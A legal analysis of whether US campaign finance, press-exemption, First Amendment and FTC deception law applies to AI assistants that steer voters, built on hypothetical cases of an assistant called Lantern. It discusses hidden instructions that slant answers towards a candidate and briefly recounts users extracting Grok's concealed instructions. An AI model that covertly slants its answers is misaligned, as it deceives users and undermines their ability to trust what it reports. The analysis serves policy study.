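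The result therefore depends on whether the voter's question is part of the message. It probably should be, because "Quill" means nothing without it. If she had asked only which candidate's housing plan was closer to her views, "Quill fits your priorities best" could be a summary of the comparison. Reasonable people could then disagree about whether it was a call to vote, so the answer would fail the second test.

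A one-sided list of Quill's merits would usually fail too. The Supreme Court used a similar standard in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007). According to the Federal Election Commission's *Electioneering Communications* (2007), a message meets that standard only if it has no reasonable interpretation other than as an appeal to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The Court allowed the adverts in that case partly because they did not mention an election or discuss a candidate's fitness for office.

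By that measure, Alexa came closer to express advocacy by calling Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record" than it would have by listing bills she had sponsored. But the user had asked for reasons to vote for Harris, and a reasonable person could see the answer as supplying arguments on request, as a teacher might for one side of a debate. So the answer probably wasn't express advocacy.

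Courts have also disagreed about the second test. An appeals court noted in 2001 that the Federal Election Commission had voted 6–0 not to enforce it in two judicial circuits, after courts there had found it invalid or effectively done so. One of those circuits upheld the test in 2012. The phrases in the first test have caused less difficulty, so a company that wants to steer voters has good reason to avoid using them.

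### The Honest Ads Act

The best-known proposal to extend these rules to the internet is the Honest Ads Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in October 2017. ProPublica's *S.1989* lists 32 cosponsors for that version, only one of them a Republican, and a subcommittee hearing in June 2018. Klobuchar reintroduced the bill with Lindsey Graham and Mark Warner in February 2023. ProPublica's *S.486* lists no action after the bill went to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

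The U.S. Senate's *Honest Ads Act* (2023) would have added certain internet messages to the definition of an electioneering communication. These messages would have been exempt from the 50,000-person test, avoiding the problem of counting an assistant's audience. But the bill covered only messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on an online platform. To count as a platform, a site or app generally had to sell political adverts and have at least 50 million monthly visitors or users in the United States. An assistant that refused political advertising would not have counted as a platform, however many people used it.

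The bill would therefore have covered some paid placement in Case 5, but not the other cases. Its separate change to the definition of "public communication" would have required the FEC to exclude messages paid for only with an organisation's internal resources, such as its employees' wages. In Case 3, the company may spend nothing on the hidden instruction beyond an engineer's wages.

Graham accused Amazon of "interfering in the election" over Alexa, but a bill he had cosponsored would not have covered Alexa's answers, because nobody had paid to place them. The drafters knew they were leaving out free content. They wanted the FEC to report regularly to Congress on ways to make political advertising "distributed online for free" more transparent.

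The bill would also have created a public file of political adverts on large platforms, covering anyone who spent more than $500 a year on such adverts on a platform. The file would have included a copy of each advert, its cost, its audience and the number of views. It would have helped people study paid messages in an assistant, but it would not have covered the assistant's ordinary answers.

### State laws that already cover the internet

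Some states define electioneering communications more broadly than federal law does, but their campaign finance laws don't govern a race for the US Senate. If Quill and Drabek were running for governor instead, those definitions could cover Lantern's answers.

Washington State includes digital communications in its definition of electioneering communications, alongside broadcasts, mailings and newspapers. A message can qualify if it identifies a state or local candidate within 60 days of an election and the sponsor's messages about that candidate reach a threshold in cost or market value. Lantern's answers would no longer be excluded because of their medium, and nobody would have to show that its maker wanted Quill to win. The problem, as with the federal definition, is that this one could cover a balanced answer as easily as a slanted one. Lantern's maker would probably argue that a company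 does not sponsor a political message merely by running a product that answers questions.

Vermont's definition comes closer to describing steering. It covers internet messages that promote, support, attack or oppose a clearly identified candidate, even if they don't expressly tell people how to vote. The one-sided list of Quill's merits would fit that description, unlike a balanced comparison. An unplanned skew (Case 1) might also fit, since an answer can promote a candidate without anyone intending it to. Lantern's maker could still argue that the definition doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, because Vermont's examples are mostly ways of reaching the public at large, such as broadcasts, billboards and mass emails, and Lantern gives each answer to one person who asked for it.

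## Do the press exemption and the First Amendment protect an assistant's answers?

A newspaper can endorse Quill on its front page, at its own expense, without reporting it to the FEC, because Congress exempted the press from much of campaign finance law. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether that exemption covers an AI assistant. If it does, Lantern's maker could tune Lantern to help Quill, perhaps even on her campaign's advice, without making a contribution. The First Amendment would protect the company less. It restricts what lawmakers can ban, but they can still require disclosure and limit contributions to candidates.

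### The exemption and its test

The Act excludes the cost of a news story, commentary or editorial that a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or "other periodical publication" distributes, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. To decide whether an outlet qualifies, the FEC asks three questions:

- Is the company a press entity?
- Does a party, political committee or candidate own or control it?
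- Was it performing a "legitimate press function" at the time? The FEC considers whether the material was available to the general public and whether it took the same form as the outlet's usual output.

Much of this test comes from a lawsuit Reader's Digest brought to stop an FEC investigation. In February 1980, while Senator Edward Kennedy was running for president, the magazine published an article about his car accident at Chappaquiddick. It had commissioned a computer reenactment of the crash and sent videotapes of it to television stations, and NBC showed 12 seconds. A complaint accused the magazine of illegally spending corporate money to hurt Kennedy, and the magazine sued after the FEC sent it 15 questions.

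Judge Leval (1981), in *Reader's Digest Ass'n v. Federal Election Commission*, refused to stop the FEC's investigation but limited it at first to who owned the magazine and whether the magazine had acted as a press entity in sending out the tapes. The FEC could ask about sources, research, motives or links to a campaign only if it found that the exemption didn't apply. Leval wrote that the exemption would not cover a partisan newspaper that sent sound trucks through the streets on election day to denounce a candidate, because the newspaper would be spreading its news but not acting in its role as a newspaper. The FEC found no evidence that Reader's Digest had stepped outside its role as a publisher, and in August 1981 it found no probable cause to believe the magazine had broken the law.

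Leval's limits would greatly help Lantern's maker. In Case 3, where the company tunes Lantern alone, the best evidence would be the chief executive's email about wanting Drabek to lose, and the FEC could not ask for it. In Case 4, the FEC could not ask about the talking points from Quill's campaign manager. Several commissioners, quoted in the FEC's 2006 internet rule, went further and concluded that coordination with a candidate is irrelevant to whether the exemption applies. On that view, a press entity could lawfully do tuning that would probably be an illegal contribution from any other corporation.

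The exemption might even help a foreign company. Congress disqualified outlets owned by parties, political committees or candidates, but did not mention foreign owners. If DeepSeek's assistant counted as press, DeepSeek could argue that urging Americans to vote for Quill was not an expenditure, so the ban on foreign expenditures did not apply.

### From newspapers to apps

The FEC has extended the press exemption to new media several times, adding cable programming in 1996 and "any Internet or electronic publication" in 2006. An outlet doesn't need a print edition or a fixed publishing schedule to qualify. But the FEC declined to exempt all blogging, because some blogs carry no news or commentary and some other technologies deserve the exemption just as much. For the same reasons, it probably wouldn't exempt AI assistants as a class and would look at what a particular one does.

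A biased outlet can still qualify for the press exemption. In *AO 2005-16*, an advisory opinion about a group of partisan websites called Fired Up, the FEC concluded that a press entity keeps the exemption even if it expressly tells people how to vote. The FEC also noted that Fired Up produced many of its own stories and controlled everything on its sites from day to day.

The closest precedents for an assistant concern a company called Ethiq. Its app asked users about their political views and scored candidates by how well they matched those views, which is close to Case 2, where a user asks for a recommendation. The FEC's *AO 2015-12* (2015) compared the app to the voter guides that corporations may lawfully distribute, and concluded that displaying factual information about candidates this way was not a contribution. It did not rely on the press exemption.

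Ethiq came back the next year with a plan to send users political news that an algorithm would tailor to their opinions. In *Advisory Opinion 2016-01* (2016), the FEC agreed by a 6–0 vote that this was press activity. It saw little difference between Ethiq's tailoring and the personal recommendations on The New York Times' website.

| Product | Who wrote or selected the content | Did it support candidates? | Result |
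|---|---|---|---|
| Fired Up websites (2005) | The company, which wrote many of the stories and controlled the rest | Yes, openly | Press exemption applies |
| Ethiq's matching app (2015) | An algorithm scored candidates against the user's answers | Ethiq said no | Not a contribution, by analogy with voter guides |
| Ethiq's news service (2016) | Journalists and outside sources; an algorithm tailored the selection | Ethiq said no | Press exemption applies |
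| Lantern | A model writes a new answer for each user | Depends on the case | Undecided |

### Is an assistant a press entity?

Lantern does much of what a news outlet does. It finds reports about Quill and Drabek, summarises them and gives the result to anyone who signs up. Its answers about candidates take the same form as its other answers, so they would probably count as its usual output. According to Cooksey, its maker wouldn't have to be a news company, because the exemption can cover other businesses when they do media work. Cooksey cited earlier matters involving Wal-Mart and Northwest Airlines.

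However, nobody at the company reads an answer before the voter does. The FEC based its approval of Ethiq's news service on the company's use of journalists and its editorial control over what they wrote. Ethiq's algorithm chose which articles each person saw, but the articles existed before anyone asked for them. Lantern's answer to a voter may never appear on anyone else's screen, so it does not fit easily under the term "periodical publication". A company would also have difficulty calling an answer its editorial if it tells the public that its assistant has no political opinions, as many do in some form.

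The lack of an editor is the most serious of these objections, but it is stronger in some of the five cases than in others. In Case 1, nobody planned the skew towards Quill. In Case 3, the chief executive did decide to steer voters, and his hidden instruction is the nearest thing Lantern has to an editorial line. The exemption therefore fits deliberate steering better than accidental steering. This is uncomfortable, but it follows from a law that lets newspaper owners campaign for whomever they like. A regulator could reply that a secret instruction is more like Leval's sound trucks than an editorial, but that would be hard to sustain because the FEC compares the form of the material, not its slant, with the outlet's usual output.

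The three Republican commissioners who heard the Twitter case in 2021 would probably have given an assistant the benefit of the doubt. Dickerson and Trainor argued that Twitter was likely a press entity because 15% of American adults regularly got news there, and because choosing which news to distribute is central to the news business. They compared Twitter's decision to block the New York Post's articles to the judgement behind The New York Times' slogan, "All The News That's Fit To Print". They took the same view of Facebook in parallel complaints.

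In the case of the open letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor applied the press exemption to someone who gave material to a news outlet. They wrote that even if Michael Morell's letter had been a thing of value, the exemption would have covered it because Morell wrote it to get a news story or commentary published. If Lantern counted as press, a campaign manager who sent it talking points could try the same argument.

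These statements don't bind later commissioners. The approved opinions depend on editorial control, and under them a general-purpose assistant has only a moderate claim to the exemption. A company would have a better claim if it ran a separate news service inside its assistant, with editors who chose the sources and corrected mistakes.

### The Washington Post's Facebook ads

Complaints against The Washington Post in 2024 show how far the press exemption extends once a company has it. The Post had paid to promote some of its articles on Facebook. On 31 October, Donald Trump's campaign and the Center for American Rights filed similar complaints based on a report by the news site Semafor. They alleged that the promoted articles were critical of Trump and neutral about Kamala Harris, and that the Post had therefore made an illegal contribution to Harris.

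The Post answered that it chose the articles because they were already among the most popular on its website, and that it wanted more readers and subscribers. FEC staff recommended dismissal in their *Enforcement Priority System Dismissal Report*. They said the exemption appeared to apply, and noted that exempt spending is also free from the Act's reporting and labelling rules. The commissioners voted 4–0 to dismiss the complaints, according to the FEC's *MUR #8343*. They did so as a matter of priorities, so the vote is weaker precedent than a formal ruling on the exemption.

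The result fits an older case in which a court told the FEC that publicising a newsletter to win subscribers was a normal press function. If Lantern were press, its maker could probably buy ads showing Lantern's answers about Drabek's lawsuits, as long as the ads promoted Lantern.

Trainor and Dickerson used the Post's case to argue against the test itself. They read "the press" in the First Amendment as the technology for distributing words, which anyone may use, rather than a profession. They doubted that modern courts would let officials decide which press entities are "legitimate", and hoped that everyone would eventually have the same freedom as the Post.

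Trainor and Dickerson are right that letting a federal agency decide who counts as a journalist is risky. But their solution would also remove most of campaign finance law. If every corporation that distributes words were exempt, Lantern's maker could write Quill's leaflets at no charge and call them commentary. The Supreme Court has not gone that far, as they acknowledged with regret.

### What the Constitution adds

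The Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that the institutional press has no constitutional privilege beyond that of other speakers. So if Lantern's maker fails the press test, it can still argue that Lantern's answers are speech. How much that would help depends on whether the maker is spending on its own message or giving to a candidate, a distinction the Court drew in *Buckley*.

Treating the assistant's answers as speech would help the company very little in Case 4. A leaflet is speech, but a printer who gives Quill $2,000 worth of leaflets still makes a contribution. The company would also have to report independent expenditures, because the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for them, including in *Citizens United* itself. Under the press exemption, the answers would be neither contributions nor reportable expenditures.

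Case 3 is different. The Act's text still forbids corporations to make expenditures as well as contributions, and they may spend independently only because *Citizens United* held that banning independent spending violated their freedom of speech. If an assistant's answers weren't speech, a regulator could argue that the ban still applied to the tuning. This argument would be hard to win, because the regulator would have to show that "vote for Quill" is express advocacy while denying that it is speech.

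The question matters more for new laws, for example if a state banned assistants from recommending candidates or required them to treat all candidates evenly. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Cooksey quoted the Court's conclusion that choosing what to publish, "whether fair or unfair", is an exercise of editorial judgement. If courts treated Lantern like a newspaper, they would probably strike down a law requiring it to treat candidates evenly.

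*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere with those choices merely to achieve a better balance of views. The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

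Parts of an assistant's behaviour fall on each side of that line. Its developer writes policies about political questions and trains the model to follow them, which looks like setting content standards. But nobody chose a tilt towards Quill that the model picked up from its training data, so that tilt looks more like the algorithms the Court set aside.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The best-known ruling on this came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, comparing its chatbots to video game characters, whose words the First Amendment protects.

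Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. Futurism reports that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot). Garcia's side had argued that speech requires a person who intends to communicate something. They cited an appeals court's refusal to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

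The cat is not a close comparison, because nobody trained Blackie on a written policy about how to discuss elections. The free speech group FIRE also objected, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), that Conway had misused Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. Conway's ruling is a trial judge's refusal to end a case early, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it did not concern political answers. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts it with a ruling in which a Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive.

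Other courts have since faced similar arguments. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions from several large technology companies. Techdirt's scathing *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) describes the ruling as protecting a company's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend speech. If courts applied that distinction to assistants, Alexa's refusal to give reasons to vote for Trump would have more protection than the reasons it gave to vote for Harris.

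*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech and that treating it otherwise would be worse, because the government could then decide what answers an assistant may give. Barthold has since become a fellow at NetChoice, the technology trade group in the *Moody* case. In a panel transcript from NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive, but that it is wrong to treat either everything or nothing about a chatbot as speech. She shared Barthold's worry about officials who want to control which viewpoints people encounter.

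Iorio's approach suits steering better, because the five cases differ mainly in what people at the company chose to do. A person wrote the hidden instruction about Drabek and had a message to convey. Unplanned skew has no human author or message, so the company has a weaker claim that the skew is its own expression.

### Can a company claim both editorial freedom and neutrality?

This seems to leave Lantern's maker with two conflicting defences. If it says that Lantern's answers express its editorial judgement, a complainant can quote that as evidence that the maker meant to help Quill. But calling the skew an accident undercuts the maker's claim to have been expressing anything.

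This bind mostly doesn't exist under the commercial-purpose rule, which says that activity for genuine business reasons is not a contribution. The rule doesn't require neutrality, so the FEC could allow the donation app that featured only Democrats. The Post made both arguments in one response, since it had exercised editorial judgement to sell subscriptions. Twitter said it had deliberately blocked the New York Post's articles and that its search problems were a mistake. The FEC found no reason to believe that either was an illegal contribution.

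The company also rarely needs both defences for the same answers. In Case 1 it can truthfully say that nobody meant to influence the election, so the answers aren't a contribution and don't need First Amendment protection. In Case 3 it can't honestly call the skew an accident, so it loses nothing by claiming editorial freedom.

If Lantern's maker defended "vote for Quill" as its own editorial, it would largely give up the commercial-purpose rule and have to rely on the press exemption. Dickerson and Trainor would protect a one-sided commercial decision only if the company did not make it to encourage people to vote a particular way, and that is the purpose of an endorsement. The company would also have to explain the editorial to customers who thought they were using a neutral product.

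### The voter's right to hear

Courts can protect an assistant's answers without deciding whether a machine or its maker is speaking, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before it would be delivered. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that even Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive its chatbots' "speech".

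Branum, a free speech advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warned that if chatbots' output had no legal protection, a government could require them to recognise only two genders. An order to praise the governor would raise the same problem. Users could object to either order even if courts agreed that the company running the chatbot had expressed nothing.

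This ground is strongest in Case 2, because the voter wants Lantern's recommendation and a ban would keep it from her. It is weaker in Cases 3 and 4, where she asked for advice based on her own priorities and has little interest in receiving advice that somebody secretly slanted towards Quill. Her interest in knowing about the slant is much stronger, and the Court has long accepted informing voters as a reason for disclosure. A state that required Lantern's maker to reveal an instruction to slant the advice could therefore argue that it was protecting the same listeners.

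## Who could enforce US law, and what stands in the way?

Only the FEC can bring the government's civil cases under the federal campaign finance statute, and from 1 May 2025 until after the 2026 midterms it had too few commissioners to investigate anyone. Some federal and state officials have turned to consumer-protection law, which lets them pursue the maker of a biased chatbot without proving that the maker wanted to influence an election. These officials don't need the other political party's agreement, and critics fear they will use this freedom to target chatbot answers they dislike.

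### A complaint about Lantern

Suppose Drabek's campaign manager suspects that Lantern's maker, at the request of Quill's campaign, has told the assistant to bring up Drabek's lawsuits. She files a complaint with the FEC on 1 October. She must sign it, swear to it before a notary and identify her sources for anything she doesn't know first-hand. The FEC then has five days to send the company a copy, and the company has 15 days to explain why the agency should take no action.

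Next, the FEC's lawyers write a report recommending an outcome. This usually takes months, so the election would be over before the commissioners read it. If four of them find reason to believe that someone broke the law, the FEC can subpoena documents and question the company's staff under oath. After the investigation, it again needs four votes to find "probable cause". It must then try to negotiate a settlement, and if that fails, it needs four votes to sue. It can't itself fine a company for an illegal contribution.

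The manager would struggle to find strong enough evidence for her complaint. She could ask Lantern about both candidates a thousand times and might find that it mentions Drabek's lawsuits in 80% of answers about him and Quill's in 5% of answers about her. The company would reply that newspapers wrote far more about Drabek's lawsuits. Her figures would fit that explanation as well as they fit a secret instruction, and the Gmail complaint failed on similar evidence. Seeing the instruction would settle the matter, but she can't demand it, and the FEC can't subpoena it at this stage.

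Users sometimes extract a chatbot's hidden instructions anyway. In February 2025, users got Grok to display its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee. A complainant who found a similar line about Drabek would have evidence of a decision, which the Gmail complainants never had. But chatbots can invent instructions when users ask for them, so the company could dispute the text. If the company had retrained Lantern instead, there would be no such line to find. Even a genuine instruction wouldn't show whether Quill's campaign had asked for it.

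### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum of four after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Trey Trainor left five months later to run for Congress. Only two commissioners remained, Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

Broussard (2026) reported in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that a year into the gap, already the longest in the agency's history, the FEC could not resolve enforcement cases, write rules, issue advisory opinions or litigate most lawsuits. Its staff still reviewed campaigns' financial reports, accepted complaints and recommended outcomes. Staff could therefore have recommended an outcome for a complaint about Lantern, but the case would have remained unresolved.

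The loss of advisory opinions also hurts companies that want to obey the law. In 2015, Ethiq asked the FEC whether its candidate-matching app was legal and got an answer. A developer wondering in 2026 whether its assistant could recommend candidates had no way to get one.

The law and the FEC's existing regulations and opinions stayed in force. The FEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a contribution made in October 2026 could lead to one until October 2031. However, a complaint about it would join a long queue. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counts more than 300 waiting cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit.

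Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them along party lines on 1 December, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate was expected to vote on 7 December on a list of more than 100 nominees, including both. Republicans had reason to hurry because Democrats were about to take control of the Senate.

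If the Senate confirms the nominees, the FEC will have four commissioners, two from each party, and all four will have to agree before it can investigate. A single commissioner who shared Sean Cooksey's view of the press exemption could block an investigation into Lantern. The agency would also have fewer experienced people to do the work. It estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

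### Private lawsuits and prosecutors

The Act lets a complainant sue the FEC in the federal district court in Washington if the agency dismisses her complaint or fails to act on it within 120 days. In a suit over delay, she wins only if the judge finds the delay unreasonable, and the FEC can cite its missing commissioners as a reason for it. If the judge rules against the FEC and it doesn't comply within 30 days, she may sue the alleged violator herself.

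In 2021, the gun-safety group Giffords sued the National Rifle Association over alleged coordination with campaigns after the FEC missed a court's deadline to act.

Such a suit would appeal to Drabek's campaign because a plaintiff can demand a defendant's internal documents. The campaign might obtain the chief executive's emails without a vote by the FEC. But the company would first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and a suit based only on unequal answers might not survive. The plaintiff must also have been harmed personally. Drabek could argue that illegal help to his opponent put him at a disadvantage. A voter who merely wanted the law enforced would probably fail, though she might succeed if the violation had denied her information that the Act requires someone to disclose.

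The Justice Department can act without the FEC. It prosecutes "knowing and willful" violations, and a grand jury can subpoena the company's records. Under the Act's main criminal penalties, violations totaling $2,000 or more in a calendar year carry up to a year in prison, and those totaling $25,000 or more carry up to five years. Whether the chief executive faces prison could therefore depend on how the company's gift to the campaign is valued. If his company spent $400,000 retraining Lantern at the request of Quill's campaign, the gift is far above the $25,000 threshold. If an engineer spent ten minutes typing an instruction and prosecutors had to value the gift by its cost, it would be below both thresholds.

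Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew he was breaking the law. He could cite the FEC's decisions in favour of Twitter and Google, and its 2024 opinion that a group may plan a door-knocking operation with a candidate. No court has applied the ban on corporate contributions to an assistant's answers, so a criminal trial would be a poor place to first test that theory. An email admitting that the plan was illegal would make the case much easier to prove.

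### What the FEC decided about AI in 2024

The FEC had a chance to write rules on AI before it lost its quorum. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it to clarify that the Act's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive deepfakes. In September 2024 the commissioners agreed that it does, but they issued an interpretive rule instead of new regulations. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads existing law and adds no new duties.

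The ban covers candidates and their employees or agents who falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It also covers anyone who falsely claims to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

If Quill's staff set up a chatbot that posed as Drabek's campaign and announced that he had quit the race, they would violate the first part. Anyone who ran a fake Drabek chatbot that collected donations would violate the second. But Lantern answers under its own name, so neither part covers its slanted answers, even if they are false. The first part also doesn't apply to outsiders, so if Lantern's maker acted alone, it could have Lantern impersonate Drabek's campaign without breaking this ban, as long as Lantern didn't ask for money.

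Public Citizen's petition concerned fabricated audio and video, so the commissioners did not have to consider whether a company might bias its own product. For most of the next two years, no later commissioners could have taken up that question.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their products' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Both commissioners, who are Republicans, voted for it. Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, mainly to counter state AI laws. The FTC singled out Colorado's law, which it thinks pushes companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination.

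AI companies advertise their assistants as tools for finding information and solving problems, so people reasonably assume that an assistant is trying to give an accurate and useful answer. Under this theory, a company that secretly designs its assistant to pursue some other goal has misled its customers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes this from ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology. The FTC would also accept disclosure as a defence, but only if the notice is prominent enough to change what customers expect, which a line in the terms of service would not be.

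The proposal doesn't deal specifically with candidates, but the theory fits some kinds of steering better than campaign finance law does. The FTC would have to show that the company misled its customers, and it wrote that the motive for doing so is irrelevant. It would need neither a call to vote nor contact with a campaign. Applied to the five cases, the theory would probably give these results:

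| Case | Would the FTC's theory cover it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Skew nobody planned | No, unless the company made a specific promise that it knew to be false |
| 2. A recommendation the user asked for | No; the assistant is doing what the user wanted |
| 3. Deliberate tuning by the company alone | Yes, unless the company prominently disclosed it |
| 4. Deliberate tuning together with a campaign | Yes, on the same terms; the campaign's role adds nothing |
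| 5. The campaign pays the assistant's maker | Yes, if the company hid the arrangement from users |
| 5. The campaign pays a consultant to seed the web | Probably not; the assistant's maker has steered nothing |

The FTC can also demand internal documents during an investigation, without a vote like the FEC's. That would get around the main obstacle facing Drabek's campaign manager. The FTC's power to act on those documents is more limited. It can explain to companies how it reads the law in a policy statement, but courts don't have to agree. For a first offence of this kind, it can generally order a company to stop but can't fine it, and the order could easily come after the election.

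The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on 7 July and took comments until the end of the month. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the agency did not say whether or when it would adopt a final version. It appears not to have adopted one by early December.

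### Can the FTC police political bias?

*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, makes the most detailed legal objection. It argues that the FTC regulates commercial speech, which proposes a sale, and that most of an assistant's answers don't propose one. In 2004 the progressive group MoveOn asked the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, refused because nobody could judge the slogan without judging the news. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 made a bolder promise, to be free of political "prejudice or bias of any kind", and the paper argues that the FTC could not have enforced that either.

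Szóka and colleagues do accept that some claims about a publication's contents can be challenged. In 1967 the FTC acted against the publisher Rodale Press, which had advertised a health encyclopedia as a way to prevent most diseases. The agency had to rule only on whether the adverts were true, not on the book's contents. Even so, they would limit such cases to health claims that are easy to disprove.

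Their objection is strong when a company makes only a vague promise of accuracy. OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable is an aspiration, and a regulator could prove it false on political questions only by deciding which political answers are correct. The objection is weaker when a company makes a specific promise about how it builds its product. If Lantern's maker advertised that it gives Lantern no instructions about individual candidates, the FTC could check that claim by reading the instructions, without judging whether Lantern describes Drabek's lawsuits fairly.

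Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), dispute that there is an accurate version of an assistant from which a company might depart. Every developer has to choose which answers to reward in training. By their argument, the FTC would be comparing Lantern with a neutral version that never existed.

This is a good reason to leave unplanned skew alone. But when an assistant has a hidden instruction about one candidate, the obvious comparison is the same assistant without that instruction. The three groups also agree that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims, but they want it to stay away from the substance of the answers.

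The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wanted the proposal to go further. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) called the proposal an important step but complained that it overlooked foreign governments, which publish material for AI models to absorb and repeat. FDD wants assistants to tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversary's state media.

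A similar label could help with the consultant in Case 5, who fills the web with pages about Quill. Lantern could tell users that its answer came mostly from pages her campaign had paid for. But Lantern's maker may not know who paid, and a consultant's page is harder to recognise than a well-known state broadcaster's.

### Missouri's letters about Trump

Most states have their own laws against deceptive business practices, and their attorneys general can enforce them without federal action. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta under the state's consumer-protection law. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and several had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers who expected neutral facts, and demanded internal records about how they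 design their chatbots' answers. He also suggested that companies whose chatbots give biased answers could lose their federal legal protection for content that other people post online.

Missouri's evidence was poor. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, so a chatbot that puts Trump last hasn't misstated a fact. The test came from a conservative website, which reported that two of the six chatbots had put Trump first and that Microsoft's Copilot had refused to rank the presidents. Microsoft still got a letter. Trump was also already in his second term, so the answers were not about a candidate in a current race.

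Bailey had not sued any of the four companies over the rankings when he left for a senior post at the FBI that September. But one question put to six chatbots had been enough for him to demand the kind of records that the FEC needs four votes to subpoena.

### Buying "unbiased" AI

The federal government can also influence AI companies as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so a developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts.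 A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

The neutrality principle would forbid an instruction to mention Drabek's lawsuits, but only in the version that the government buys. Lantern's maker could keep the instruction in its public app, sell agencies a copy without it, and might never breach the contract terms. If the bias were in the trained model itself, both versions would probably share it, and the government could object to the version it bought.

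Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the order may well be lawful as a purchasing rule, since the government can generally choose what its own tools say. They object to using it as a guide to what private companies may tell everyone else. The order lists ideas the administration dislikes, including critical race theory and "transgenderism", and the FTC's proposal came from a later order that they say builds on it. In its own examples, the FTC also warned of developers who want to correct "historical injustices" or promote "so-called 'equity'", which are mostly concerns of the left.

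### Could officials demand favourable answers?

An official could pressure an AI company into giving kinder answers about the president without winning a case. A company that receives a demand for years of internal records must pay lawyers to answer it, and if it also sells to the government, it could lose contracts. It might decide that the cheapest response is to soften what its assistant tells people about the president, and the public would probably never find out. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call this kind of informal pressure "jawboning" and argue that the vagueness of the FTC's proposal invites it. They add that a future commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science.

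According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's examples of possible deception include altering answers in response to political pressure. Under that theory, a company could not give in to such pressure without disclosing it. But the FTC would have to bring the case against a company for yielding to officials in the FTC's own administration, perhaps to the FTC itself.

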